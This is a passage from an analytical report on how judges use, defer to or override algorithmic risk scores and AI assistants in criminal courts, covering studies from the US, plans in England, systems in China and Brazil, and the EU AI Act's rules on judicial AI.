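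Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared offenders who scored just low enough for the tool to recommend an alternative to jail or prison with those who scored just above the cut-off. People a single point apart pose nearly the same risk, so a sudden difference in their sentences must come from the tool's recommendation. Those who just qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Still, fewer than half of the people whom the tool recommended for an alternative got one.

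### What a null result can hide

The Dane County trial is best known for its null result. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested whether commissioners made fewer mistakes with the tool and found no significant change for missed hearings, new crimes or new violent crimes. How much that result proves depends partly on how they counted mistakes.

A false negative is a defendant who gets a signature bond and then, for example, commits a new crime. A false positive is a defendant who has to post bail but would have caused no trouble without it. Nobody can observe false positives directly, because nobody sees how defendants who had to post bail would have behaved without it. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

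Random assignment lets researchers estimate how a tool changes the share of unnecessary bail orders, or false positives, without knowing how many there were. The groups with and without the tool should contain the same share of people who would behave well on a signature bond. Each of these people either receives one or has to post bail unnecessarily. If the share who receive one and behave well is a percentage point higher when commissioners see the tool, the share of unnecessary bail orders must be a percentage point lower.

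The earlier data from Imai and colleagues show how this works for new crimes:

| Share of all cases in the group | Without the tool | With the tool | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, no new crime | 494 of 943 (52.4%) | 503 of 948 (53.1%) | +0.7 points |
| Signature bond, new crime (false negative) | 211 of 943 (22.4%) | 202 of 948 (21.3%) | −1.1 points |
| Unnecessary bail (false positive) | Unknown | Unknown | −0.7 points |

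The combined rate of both kinds of mistake fell by just under 2 points, with a margin of error of about 7 points either way on these raw counts. The result rules out a large change in the court's accuracy but is compatible with a modest improvement or a modest decline.

Decisions can also change while error rates stay flat, as seems to have happened in the final results. Danser and colleagues found statistically significant shifts in bail decisions but no significant difference in new crimes (28% of cases with the tool and 27% without), missed hearings or days in jail before trial. They offer two tentative explanations. The tool may have sorted people poorly, since defendants with high scores missed court only slightly more often than those with low scores. Bail itself may also have made little difference to behaviour. They estimate, for example, that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave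 on a signature bond but not on low cash bail. If the other 95% would have behaved the same way whatever the commissioner decided, even a perfectly accurate score could hardly have reduced crime.

The null result is therefore weak evidence about function creep, because it concerns what happened after the hearing rather than who made the decision. A tool could determine every ruling in a court without changing the crime rate. The better evidence against de facto judging in Dane County is the 5.6-point pull and the many recommendations that commissioners refused.

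Both results come from one county and one simple instrument. The same commissioners decided cases in both groups, so they could have carried habits from one into the other. The trial compared cases with and without the score over the same period, so its main results do not measure whether the tool's influence on decisions was growing.

### Whether the influence grows

Studies that follow courts over several years can address drift more directly. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges appeared to use the scores less as time passed, and they infer that judges did not find them useful. This counts against the claim that repeated acceptance makes judges less independent, since experience with the tool seems, if anything, to have made Virginia's judges more willing to do without it.

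Judges remained systematically lenient towards young people with high scores. This counts against another explanation, that judges had learned which offenders score low and no longer needed the box to identify them. Youth adds heavily to the score, so judges who had learned to score offenders as the tool does would have become harsher towards the young.

Judges may not follow a risk tool's recommendations even when its use is mandatory. In 2011 Kentucky made risk scores a mandatory part of the bail decision. Pruss (2023), citing earlier research in *Ghosting the Machine*, reports that the reform did not increase the overall number of releases because judges ignored many of the lenient recommendations. This is compatible with Albright's finding that such recommendations made lenient decisions more likely in marginal cases, since a recommendation may change a close decision without changing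 what a judge does in routine cases.

Pennsylvania is the most extreme example of judges ignoring a risk tool. In 2010 its legislature ordered a risk tool for sentencing, and the state's sentencing commission spent almost a decade developing one. Courts received it in the first months of the pandemic. Pruss interviewed 23 criminal judges and other legal officials across the state, and found that judges routinely ignored the tool. They called it "useless", "boring" and "a non-thing". Some did not know that their courts were supposed to use it. One judge did not know whether the recommendation would arrive by email or some other way, and another was attending an online training session during the interview.

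Pruss attributes judges' dismissal of the tool more to how the state had designed and introduced it than to distrust of computers. Some judges did object on principle, and one told Pruss, "I was elected to be a judge, not a robot." But most wanted more data at sentencing, and even enthusiasts for risk assessment dismissed this tool. After years of public opposition, the commission had stopped showing judges the risk score. The tool only advised them to order more information about low-risk and high-risk offenders, usually a presentence report. In some counties judges learned little from these reports that they could not learn by talking to the defendant, and in others the reports already included a different risk score. Ordering one could take 60 days, which a low-risk offender might have to spend in jail.

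Twenty-three interviews cannot establish how often judges across the state ignored the tool, and judges may exaggerate their independence when a researcher asks about it. But the commission's own early analysis also found no effect, which makes the account more credible. The Pennsylvania case is a reminder that a tool must have some influence on judges before that influence can expand. It is a poor guide to tools that save judges work, because this one created more work for them.

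None of these studies establishes what happens over a decade or more. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) still call for longitudinal research on how overrides change, and their reassuring conclusion about time trends relies mainly on evidence from Virginia.

### Are judges right to depart?

High override rates show that judges retain control. Whether defendants and the public benefit is a separate matter, and the studies disagree about it.

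Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated that following the tool's recommendation in every Dane County case would have led to more unnecessary bail orders than the commissioners made. In about 70% of disagreements, the tool recommended cash bail and the commissioner granted a signature bond. Unlike the tool, the commissioners had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and they sometimes heard from the defence about the person's job, family and time in the area.

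Which system is better depends partly on how bad each kind of mistake is. For missed hearings, the data show that the commissioners did clearly better than the tool if an unnecessary bail order is at least 1.63 times as bad as a mistaken release. For violent crime, they did clearly better even if an unnecessary bail order is only 0.35 times as bad. Below those values the comparison is ambiguous, and the tool was not clearly better at any value the researchers tried. They also gave the same facts to Llama 3, a language model that is now well out of date, and asked it to choose between release and bail. Like the tool, it would have imposed far more unnecessary bail than the commissioners did.

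By contrast, most of the 62 bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than the algorithm they overrode. The findings conflict partly because the studies used different measures. According to Ben-Michael and colleagues, that study measured misconduct among released defendants, while their own also counted unnecessary bail. The tools and courts differed too, and an override is more likely to help where the recommendation is poor.

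The successful judges' decisions may be more instructive than the average result. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that Angelova and colleagues collected details from case reports that the algorithm had not used. The judges who beat the algorithm were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances or involved a violent charge against an adult. The others were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of pretrial misconduct. Both groups rightly looked beyond the score, but only the first found useful information. Because the study covered so few judges, and only a handful beat the algorithm, this pattern is a plausible lead but not yet a rule that courts could teach.

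Researchers also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Kleinberg and colleagues, whose work Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also review, found that judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% at nearly the same rate as defendants with a predicted risk of 48%. In their simulations, an algorithm could have reduced crime by up to 24.7% or the jail population by up to 41.9%. On this reading, judges who override a good score mostly add random error.

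Stevenson and Doleac reply that judges may predict better than such simulations suggest but have goals other than the lowest crime rate. Their best evidence is how judges treat young offenders. Risk tools give young offenders high scores because they are more likely to reoffend, while judges have long shown them mercy because they consider them less blameworthy. The tool adds 2 points to Daniel's score because he is 21, though the judge may give him a lighter sentence for the same reason.

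This conflict limited the effect of Virginia's tool. After its introduction, the probability of incarceration for offenders under 23 rose by 4 percentage points relative to older offenders. The researchers estimate that if judges had followed every recommendation, it would have risen by 15 points, and young offenders' sentences would have become 53% longer relative to those of older offenders. By overriding the tool, judges lost some of its predictive value but kept many young people from being incarcerated, and whether that was an error depends on the purposes of punishment.

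The reply is stronger for sentencing than for bail. The law required the judges in Kleinberg's data to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest, so leniency toward young defendants was not officially one of their reasons. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that it influences bail decisions anyway.

### Who gets the benefit of an override

When judges use their discretion to give less weight to risk scores for one group, they can leave another group worse off. In Virginia, judges sentenced Black offenders more harshly than white offenders with the same risk score. Statewide, the tool did not measurably widen the racial gap, although the data could not rule out a moderate increase in sentence length. The gap did widen in the courts that responded most to the score, partly because Black offenders had higher scores and partly because judges in those courts were more willing to excuse a high score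 when the offender was white.

Pruss reports a similar pattern from Kentucky, where judges disregarded lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. An audit of the algorithm alone would not detect this disparity, because it arises only when a judge decides whether to follow the recommendation.

In Dane County, the tool may have affected decisions about women and men differently. With the tool, the share of women who received a signature bond rose from 79% to 84%, while the share of men who received one fell from 74% to 72%. Imai and colleagues treat such differences as only suggestive, which seems right given that the data include just 400 women. The final results showed no change in measures of racial fairness.

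Discretion does not always work against disadvantaged groups. In a Pennsylvania child-neglect service that Pruss describes, the staff who screened calls reduced a racial disparity in an algorithm's recommendations by looking at each case as a whole. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of 21 articles on criminal justice tools, which found little evidence that the tools affect racial groups differently, but also few good studies. So overrides are not always biased, but the evidence does show that a court should not treat a high override rate as proof that its defendants are getting individual justice.

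### Why the scores did not take over

One explanation is that judges never trusted the scores enough to give them a larger role. They had reason for doubt. Stevenson and Doleac found that even under ideal conditions their predictions explained less than 3% of the variation in who reoffended in Virginia. Judges there saw a category and, if they turned the pages, a number that ranked offenders, but no probability. A judge who has read the file may reasonably think such a score adds little. If this explanation is right, more accurate tools could cause the function creep that today's tools have not.

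The other explanation is that risk scores influence decisions mainly through the rules attached to them, and that those rules were weak. *Judging Risk*, a law review article on Virginia, points out that states have made the instruments advisory instead of presumptive or mandatory. Judges in Virginia complied with the sentencing guidelines in about 80% of cases, and had to justify any departure in writing. When the tool recommended an alternative punishment, they could ignore it without explanation, because the ordinary sentence still complied with the guidelines, and they did so more than half the time. The comparison is rough, since a range of sentences is easier to comply with than a specific recommendation. But the same judges, reading the same worksheet, deferred much more often when they had to justify a departure in writing.

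The jump at Virginia's cut-off also supports this explanation. The cut-off that officials chose had its own effect, beyond any information about danger, as did the bail recommendations that Albright studied in Kentucky.

The effects of Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders are harder to explain by judges' trust in its predictions. The tool could only authorise longer sentences, by raising the upper limit of the guidelines for people with high scores. People just above a cut-off received sentences 34% longer than those just below it, but sentences for sex offenders as a whole fell after Virginia introduced the tool. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that low scores may have given judges political cover to be lenient, as a lenient recommendation may do at bail, but they did not test this.

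Rules can also let a score influence a decision before the judge sees it. Most felony convictions in Virginia come from guilty pleas, and prosecutors and defence lawyers have the score while they negotiate. In Dane County the lawyers on both sides received the printout whenever the commissioner did. If a prosecutor asks for bail because of a high score and the commissioner agrees, the score has influenced the decision even if the commissioner never looks at it. The trial's comparison includes this indirect effect but cannot separate it from the score's direct effect on the commissioner.

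Judges in Pennsylvania barely noticed the risk tool, and distrust or indifference seems enough to explain its low influence there. In Virginia, judges responded to a ticked box on a form but felt free to disregard it, so the rules explain more. The low influence of risk scores is therefore less secure than it looks from the override rates, because an administrator can change a form more easily than a judge's opinion of statistics. In 2009 Virginia began formally considering judges' compliance with the guidelines when they came up for reappointment. If it had also counted each refusal of an alternative punishment as a departure, judges would have had a reason to follow the score whether or not they believed it.

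## AI research, summaries and draft judgments in criminal courts

Virginia's judges could ignore a risk score because it reached them as a box on a form, separate from the rest of the case. A search result, a summary or a draft judgment is harder to set aside, because the judge reasons from it. If she distrusts it, she has to go back to the case law or the file. A summary also contains no recommendation to override, so courts can't count departures from it as they do with risk scores. What outsiders know about these tools comes mostly from descriptions of their output rather than from observing judges who use them.

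### The assistants planned for the Crown Court

On 9 June 2026, David Lammy, the minister responsible for justice in England and Wales, announced AI legal assistants for the Crown Court. The Ministry of Justice's *AI tech ambition to deliver smarter justice for victims* describes their role as routine casework, including research and case analysis. According to Scottish Legal News' *England*, officials compared the tools to digital paralegals that would summarise documents, look up precedents and manage files.

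Accounts differ on who will use the tools. The ministry's release mentions legal professionals and staff, Scottish Legal News reported that judges would get them, and New Law Journal's *Artificial intelligence roll-out to tackle Crown Court delays* (2026) lists judges alongside lawyers and court staff. This matters to defendants because a summary that a prosecutor commissions reaches the judge as one side's submission, which the defence can answer, but the defence may never see a summary that the judge commissions herself.

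Officials have also described the role of AI in different ways. O'Reilly (2026) wrote in *Using artificial intelligence to improve justice services*, a post on the blog of HM Courts and Tribunals Service, which runs the courts, that AI may in future assist with "certain aspects of judicial decision-making" but will not replace judges in final determinations. Four days later, Scottish Legal News reported the ministry's assurance that AI would play no role in judicial decision-making. The statements don't strictly conflict, because O'Reilly was writing about the future and the ministry about particular tools. But if a judge prepares a case from an AI summary, the summary plays a role in her decision, and the ministry's assurance would be true only of the final choice.

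Ministers announced the assistants when the technology was, in New Law Journal's words, "yet to be developed", and the ministry promised trials in highly controlled environments before any use in the Crown Court. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), published on 9 October, accepts AI that supports judges but not AI that replaces them. The judiciary's own pilots range from document summaries to transcription, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New Position Statement On Judicial Use Of AI* (2026).

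If developers build what ministers described, a judge would see the output while preparing a case, before the lawyers speak, and could disregard it. That is decision support, and the announced tasks do not include drafting judgments. A central steering group would have to approve any extension. Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026) describes this group as the only route for overseeing the development, testing and deployment of judicial AI tools. Wisconsin had no such body when its courts began using COMPAS scores in sentencing hearings. The group should be able to stop a summarising tool from acquiring a drafting function, but it will find it harder to notice if judges stop opening the files behind the summaries.

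Judges are closer to using a different tool, which identifies cases that are ready for trial and groups similar hearings together. This is administrative work, although the timing of a hearing matters a great deal to a defendant in custody. The Law Gazette quotes the Lady Chief Justice, who heads the judiciary, as saying that AI may eventually predict which cases will "crack", meaning that they end without a full trial, often because the defendant pleads guilty. Listing officers already make such guesses. But a judge who sees "80% likely to crack" beside a defendant's name has a forecast of his plea. If she then treats his not-guilty plea as a delaying tactic, she is using a prediction meant for scheduling courtrooms to assess the defendant.

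### ChatGPT in two rulings

A judge can also consult a chatbot that the court has not bought. In 2023 Justice Chitkara of the Punjab and Haryana High Court in India used ChatGPT while deciding a bail application. The Victorian Law Reform Commission reports that he disclosed this and said he had wanted context on bail law and had not used the answer for the facts or the merits.

On that account, ChatGPT gave decision support, which the judge saw before ruling and was free to disregard. But the distinction between context and merits is not entirely firm, because a general statement about how courts treat violent defendants becomes part of the merits once a judge decides that the applicant is one of them. Disclosing the answer in the ruling lets a higher court examine it, but comes too late for the defence to dispute it at the hearing.

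In the same year Sir Colin Birss, now the English judiciary's lead judge for AI, used ChatGPT to write part of a civil judgment. Legal Cheek quotes him as saying that the tool did a task he was about to do himself, that he knew the answer, and that he could recognise an acceptable one. These are good conditions for delegating a paragraph about settled law.

They rarely hold for a summary of a criminal file. A judge asks for a summary because she has not read the file yet, so she does not know what it should say and cannot easily recognise a bad one.

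### Chinese systems that suggest, draft and flag

Chinese courts have gone further than English ones, partly because of their workload. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) reports that the number of cases has risen roughly thirtyfold since 1978 and the number of judges only threefold, so each judge has about ten times as many cases. The government also wants to lead the world in AI and to supervise ordinary judges more closely.

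The Same Type Case Reference system, which China introduced in 2015, combines most of the tasks from search to drafting. A judge uploads a complaint or a hearing record. One program finds similar cases, another analyses how courts decided them, and a third generates a draft judgment. The system can calculate an expected sentence, and accountability rules require judges to decide consistently with earlier cases. Provinces have implemented the system differently, so some judges may not have all three programs.

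Shanghai's System 206 is specifically for criminal cases. iFlytek began developing it in 2017 with the city's courts, prosecutors and police. It helps judges find facts and authenticate evidence, transcribes hearings and displays documents in response to spoken commands. FaXin, a national language model that the Supreme People's Court introduced in 2024, covers more than criminal cases and draws on a database of 320 million legal documents and other entries.

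| System | Output | When the judge sees it | Can the judge depart? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same Type Case Reference | Similar cases, expected sentence, draft judgment | After uploading the case, before ruling | Yes, within the rules on consistency | Decision support for the search, co-adjudication for an edited draft |
| System 206 (criminal) | Evidence checks, transcripts | During the proceedings | Yes, the judge still makes the findings | Decision support |
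| Xiao Zhi 3.0, Hangzhou (civil) | Dispute summaries, assessments of evidence, drafts, some rulings | During the hearing and while drafting | Sometimes only with a written explanation | Co-adjudication, or main adjudication where it rules itself |
| FaXin | Recommendations, help with paperwork, alerts | The alert follows a ruling that differs from the recommendation | Yes, but a supervisor reviews the departure | Decision support in form, possibly de facto judging if judges always conform |

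FaXin's most important feature for criminal courts is its alerts. Ferrari and colleagues write that the system alerts supervisors whenever a judge's decision differs from its recommendation, and that the record of each action is used in the judge's performance review. Their source is a forthcoming paper by Ernest Lim and Ilya Akdemir, so other researchers need to confirm the claim. It is consistent with the Victorian Law Reform Commission's report that a court platform in Jiangxi province compares each judge's activities with those of colleagues.

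This kind of alert detects disagreement, which is a poor proxy for error. Suppose FaXin makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 of them are wrong. A careful judge corrects 60 of these and accepts the other 40. She also wrongly departs from 40 of the 900 correct recommendations. Her departures trigger 100 alerts, 60 of them for cases she got right, while the 40 wrong recommendations she accepted trigger none. If she tires of explaining herself and follows every recommendation, her performance record improves because the alerts fall from 100 to zero, but her wrong decisions rise from 80 to 100.

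Virginia's judges deferred more often when they had to justify a departure in writing, and review by a supervisor probably deters departures more than that requirement does. Defendants could not easily detect the effect, because they see the final judgment but not the data or algorithm that influenced it.

None of this shows that software decides Chinese criminal cases. Studies of System 206 cited by Ferrari and colleagues found that its benefits were uneven and that courts used it mostly in simple, high-volume cases. Similarly, judges in Pennsylvania did not adopt a tool as the officials who built it had planned. But simple cases are also where a busy judge is most likely to accept the software's output after a quick look. Ferrari and colleagues say it is unclear how many Chinese decisions involve AI at all, and without that figure nobody can calculate how often judges depart from its output.

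### Drafts and headnotes in Brazil

Brazil's courts have built several generative AI assistants, and two of them show why it matters when a draft arrives. The Supreme Court's tool, MARIA, drafts summaries and headnotes for judicial opinions, and the justices can edit and approve these drafts. A headnote condenses an opinion, so when a justice has already written the opinion, they can tell whether the headnote is right, and MARIA meets Birss's conditions.

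Logos helps prepare draft rulings and case assessments at the Superior Court of Justice. Judges may receive this output before they have formed a view, so using it can amount to co-adjudication. The court wants Logos to make its work faster and more uniform, especially in repetitive matters, where an earlier ruling may already have settled the legal question and the draft mainly has to apply it correctly.

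Athos, an older tool at the same court, groups appeals that raise similar legal questions. Internal requests to use it rose by 211% between 2020 and 2021, which Ferrari and colleagues interpret as increased reliance by court staff. The rise shows that staff used Athos more, but not whether anyone gave its groupings more weight in a particular case.

### One sentencing file from search to signature

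Suppose a court has now convicted Daniel of the burglary, and his judge must sentence him. The file has 180 pages. She uses one AI assistant for everything, and each use on its own would count as ordinary help.

| Step | What the assistant produces | What the judge no longer sees | The proposal already on the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Twelve similar burglaries | The cases outside the database | Prison, for 10 to 20 months |
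| Summary | Two pages on Daniel | The wording of the documents, and a letter | An offender who skips court |
| Question | "The file contains no expression of remorse" | Which pages the software could read | No reduction for remorse |
| Draft | Fourteen months in prison, with reasons | The sentences the draft did not consider | A complete judgment |
| Signature | A clean final version | How the earlier outputs led to the draft | Everything except her edits |

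The search goes wrong because the database leaves out many sentences. Suppose that courts passed 200 sentences for comparable burglaries and that 70 were community sentences. The assistant searches mainly appeal judgments, and offenders who stay out of prison seldom appeal, so all twelve results are prison terms. The results accurately reflect the database, but a judge who reads all twelve has no reason to think that about a third of such offenders avoided prison. Real databases have gaps too. China's public collection holds more than 160 million documents, but courts have not published everything they are required to, and Ferrari and colleagues warn that people pay too little attention to the missing cases.

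The summary then removes details that nobody thought of as information. Daniel's brother has written a character reference, which the summary reduces to "brother describes him as hard-working". In an Australian case, *Director of Public Prosecutions v Khan*, Justice Mossop gave little weight to a reference from the offender's brother because it appeared to have been written by a program such as ChatGPT. A judge can form that suspicion by reading the reference, but not by reading a one-line summary of it.

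Daniel also wrote a letter of apology to the householder. He wrote it by hand, the court scanned it as an image, and the software could not read it. Even a good summariser will lose something in a file this long. If it keeps each important fact with a probability of 98%, and the file contains 20 such facts, the chance that all 20 survive is 0.98 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 67%. One summary in three would lack at least one. (This treats the losses as independent, which they are not quite, since one unreadable document can take several facts with it.)

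Software may have processed some of the material before it enters the file. The Ministry of Justice announced in June 2026 that every probation officer in England and Wales had Justice Transcribe, a tool that records and transcribes conversations with offenders. If Daniel's probation officer works from such a transcript, the judge reads a summary of a report based on it, and a misheard word could pass through both the report and the summary into a finding.

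When the judge asks whether Daniel has shown remorse, the software's answer turns a gap in its reading into a statement about Daniel. If it had answered, "I found no expression of remorse in the 171 pages I could read," she would have read the other nine pages. The shorter answer seems to settle the matter, and it proposes a finding of fact that she should make herself.

The draft recommends 14 months and cites the range of past sentences, the missed hearing and the lack of remorse. Seeing that number first may pull the judge towards it, as it did in the anchoring experiments with judges. She checks the draft against the summary and the search results, and they all match. This is weak evidence that the draft is right, because all three depend on the same database and the same incomplete reading of the file. Two clerks who had read the file separately would have given her a better check.

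At the hearing, defence counsel mentions the apology. The judge finds the letter, rewrites the paragraph on remorse, reduces the sentence to 12 months and signs. The hearing has worked as it should, and she has exercised real judgment. But counsel could raise the apology only because he knew about it. Nobody told him that the search had returned only prison terms, so he argued for a shorter one. An appeal court would read a sensible judgment and see no sign that the initial search had taken a community sentence out of consideration.

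This is co-adjudication, and the judge set the length of the sentence at least partly herself. The choice of prison over a community sentence comes closer to de facto judging, even though the assistant did not recommend prison until the draft. She might have reached the same result with all 200 cases in front of her, but she never made the comparison, and neither the edit history nor the signature would show that she hadn't.

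The result could have been different if the judge had opened the draft only after hearing counsel. She would have recognized "no expression of remorse" as an obvious mistake and probably doubted the rest of the draft. When a judge reads a draft before the hearing, counsel has to argue against a document he has not seen.

### A test that would use judges

Neither the experiments with doctors nor the anchoring studies with judges tested AI summaries or drafts in criminal cases, so they cannot show how often a judge would miss Daniel's letter.

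A direct test would be fairly simple to design. Researchers could give all the judges the same mock file, give half of them a summary that omits one important document, and compare how many in each group took that document into account. If 20% of judges with only the file missed it and 40% of those with the summary did, the researchers would need about 80 judges in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Recruiting about 160 judges could be hard, since the survey of American federal judges, which asked for much less of their time, received 112 replies.

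Researchers could reduce the number of judges needed by giving each one several files, but judges who found one planted omission would start looking for others. Researchers could also compare judges who see a draft before deciding with judges who see it afterwards, to test whether the order matters as much as Daniel's case suggests. The most useful results would come from judges who had worked with the tool for months, since new users are probably more suspicious of it.

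### What courts stand to gain

The argument for these tools holds even if judges are careful and fair. Ferrari, a federal judge in Brazil, and her colleagues describe courts in which judges spend hours on long files that differ in only a few details, then write almost identical judgments. They cite IBM's report that some systems cut the time to process a case by more than half. IBM sells such systems, and near-identical files sound more like mass civil claims than burglary cases, so a criminal court should expect to save less time. Even a much smaller saving would matter to a defendant waiting in jail for a hearing.

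The Lady Chief Justice describes the aim as AI "doing the laundry so that judges can do the art". That is a fair description of transcription, or of writing a headnote for a finished opinion. Reading a case file is harder to classify, because 96 pages can seem routine before a handwritten apology on the next page affects the judge's decision. If AI saves a judge an hour of typing, she can spend that hour on the file. But if it saves the hour by summarising the file for her, she may never see the apology.

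Software can also catch human mistakes. If Daniel's judge forgot to subtract the weeks he had spent in custody, a program that compared her draft with the file could flag the error before she signed. A citation checker would help too. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a civil case in the US state of Georgia, a trial court's order relied on non-existent case law. By 31 January 2026, the researcher Damien Charlotin had collected more than 600 American legal decisions involving material invented by generative AI. AI therefore creates some of the need for checking, but judges have to deal with the filings they receive.

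An alert about an unusual sentence could serve the same purpose. If it went only to the judge, before she signed, she could correct a slip or confirm that she had meant to be lenient. An alert that goes to her supervisor puts pressure on her to conform, as does a profile of her past rulings that the president of the court can read.

More consistent sentences are perhaps the best argument for using AI. Some people may also trust a judge more if she uses it. In a 2025 public opinion study by Fine, Berthelot and Marsh, cited by Ferrari and colleagues, Black participants gave higher ratings for legitimacy and fair procedure than white and Hispanic participants when AI was involved in a decision, possibly because people who expect prejudice from judges see software as a check on it.

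Whether more consistent sentencing is better depends on where the sentences converge. Suppose three judges would give Daniel 8, 14 and 20 months. A system recommends the average, 14, and each judge moves halfway towards it, so the sentences become 11, 14 and 17. If judges keep starting from their own views, the range narrows no further. But if new judges learn what is normal from these sentences and then move halfway again, the next sentences are 12.5, 14 and 15.5. Ferrari and colleagues warn of this kind of loop, in which AI-influenced decisions become training data for later recommendations. The loop reduces needless harshness, but it also reduces departures made because a judge noticed something unusual about Daniel. The average stays at 14, so if courts were too severe with young burglars at the start, they would remain so, with less disagreement between judges to reveal it.

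## Laws and court rules that limit what AI may decide

Most laws and court rules on judicial AI reserve the final decision for a human. The three judges who might sentence Daniel would all satisfy such a rule because each signs her own sentence, even after the system has pulled two of those sentences towards its average. To prevent function creep, a rule also has to specify what the tool is for, so that a court can't move it to a new purpose, and address how judges use its output, so that they don't start giving it more weight. The second requirement is much harder to write into law.

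### What the EU AI Act treats as high-risk

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest ordinary duties on "high-risk" systems, which Annex III lists by use. Point 8 covers AI meant to help a judicial authority, or someone acting for it, find and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a particular case. Courts may use such systems, but the provider, usually the company that develops or sells the system, must manage its risks, document it and assess it against the Act before sale. The court also has duties of its own.

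The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, is the best guide to how officials read this entry. Point 8 joins research and application with the word "and", but the Commission reads them as alternatives, so it treats a tool that helps with either as high-risk. The guidelines will not be binding even when final, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, so a supplier could still argue that the text requires both.

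Under the draft, a system's class depends on its intended purpose, and human involvement cannot change it. A supplier can't make a drafting tool low-risk by adding that a judge must approve its output, which is a sensible answer to the claim that a judge's signature makes everything safe. But how a court uses the system is not decisive either. A sentencing recommender is high-risk whether judges glance at its proposals or adopt all of them. The entry can therefore cover a system used for a new purpose, but the classification does not change when judges give the system's proposals more weight.

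The entry applies to some people outside the court. An expert whom the court appoints and instructs may be acting on its behalf, and the European Commission includes psychologists and social services among its examples. A risk score in a report that the judge ordered could therefore be covered. The entry does not cover experts hired by the defence or lawyers who use AI to write submissions. Risk scores also come under a separate entry on law enforcement, which covers tools that assess whether a person will offend or reoffend. The Commission counts criminal courts as both law enforcement and judicial authorities.

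These rules apply only to AI systems, which the Act defines as machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate an output. A score sheet that a clerk adds up by hand, like the one that gave Daniel 6 points, is probably outside the Act, even though it can influence a bail decision as much as software can.

Under recital 61, the Act's best-known statement about judges, AI may support their decision-making power but should not replace it, and "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". Recitals explain a law's purpose and help courts interpret it, but they do not create duties. No article of the Act expressly bans a robot judge. A defendant challenging one would do better to rely on a national constitution or the right to an independent tribunal.

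### The exemption for narrow and preparatory tasks

Article 6(3) exempts a system on the Annex III list from the high-risk duties if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of a completed human activity, detects patterns or deviations in past decisions, or prepares for an assessment that someone else will make. These four conditions are meant for systems that do not materially influence the outcome. The provider judges for itself whether its system qualifies, subject to supervision. A system that profiles people, meaning it evaluates personal aspects such as their likely behaviour, can never use the exemption.

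The AI Act Service Desk, the Commission's help service for the Act, lists the draft's examples for courts:

| What the tool does | Draft classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribes a hearing | Not covered | It doesn't analyse what was said |
| Builds a chronology from the evidence | Not covered | It organises material without evaluating it |
| Sorts new claims by type of case | Covered but exempt | Narrow and preparatory |
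| Polishes the style of a finished judgment | Exempt, if covered at all | It improves completed human work |
| Checks a judge's finished draft for facts it has not addressed | Covered but exempt | It improves completed human work |
| Picks precedents by analysing the facts and suggests how they apply | High-risk | It helps apply the law |
| Drafts the reasoning or the decision | High-risk | It helps with both research and application |

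The line between arranging evidence and evaluating it is the weakest part of this scheme. A chronology of Daniel's past year might list the hearing he missed but omit his stay in hospital. No one would call that an evaluation, so the tool would fall outside the high-risk rules, yet he could be jailed because of the omission. The draft addresses this risk for summaries, since transcription may become high-risk if the software selects or summarises the key arguments as well. But a chronology also involves selection, because a useful timeline of a 180-page file can't include every event.

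The exemption for checking a finished draft is better designed because the judge has to complete her assessment before the software checks it. The software may then point out a gap without suggesting how to fill it. Such a tool could have alerted Daniel's judge that her draft did not mention pages 41 to 43 of the file.

The condition on deviations has a similar limit. Software may compare a completed decision with earlier ones and flag a difference, but it may not propose a new outcome, and a human review must consider everything that went into the original decision. The European Commission's example of an acceptable system also excludes evaluating staff performance. A system whose alerts go to a supervisor and count in the judge's appraisal, as Ferrari and colleagues describe in China, would therefore probably not qualify.

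Suppliers cannot avoid the rules by splitting a product into harmless parts. If one module extracts facts, another finds similar cases and a third proposes wording for the judgment, under the draft they are assessed together, even if the first would be exempt alone. This approach is right for the assistant in Daniel's sentencing, where each step looked like ordinary help but the sequence of steps caused the damage.

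### The article that names automation bias

Article 14 is the closest the Act comes to regulating how much weight a system's output is given. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output in any particular case. They must also be able to stay aware of "automation bias", which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely or over-rely on a system's output. Article 26 requires the court to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

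The power to disregard an output has some legal force. In the earlier example, the judge wanted to release Daniel but needed approval from a senior colleague who was away until Monday. A court that required such approval to depart from a high-risk system's output would find it difficult to show that the judge had the authority Article 26 requires.

Awareness of bias is a much weaker safeguard. Most of the junior lawyers in the dice experiment thought the number was irrelevant, but it still affected their sentences. A supplier could comply with Article 14 by printing a clear warning and providing a button marked "reject", and judges could still accept every proposal. The article doesn't limit how much judges may rely on the system or require anyone to measure how much they do. The cautions on COMPAS reports that Wisconsin introduced after *State v. Loomis* have the same gap.

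### What applies before December 2027

These duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but lawmakers moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, according to *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) by FPF, a data and privacy think tank. The amending law took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. Lawmakers blamed late technical standards and the slow creation of national bodies to assess and supervise AI in the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

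Courts with older tools may have longer to comply. The European Commission explains that a system already on the market before the cut-off comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly, though public authorities and their suppliers must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Because only design changes count, if judges came to defer to an unchanged drafting tool before then, that alone would not bring the deadline forward.

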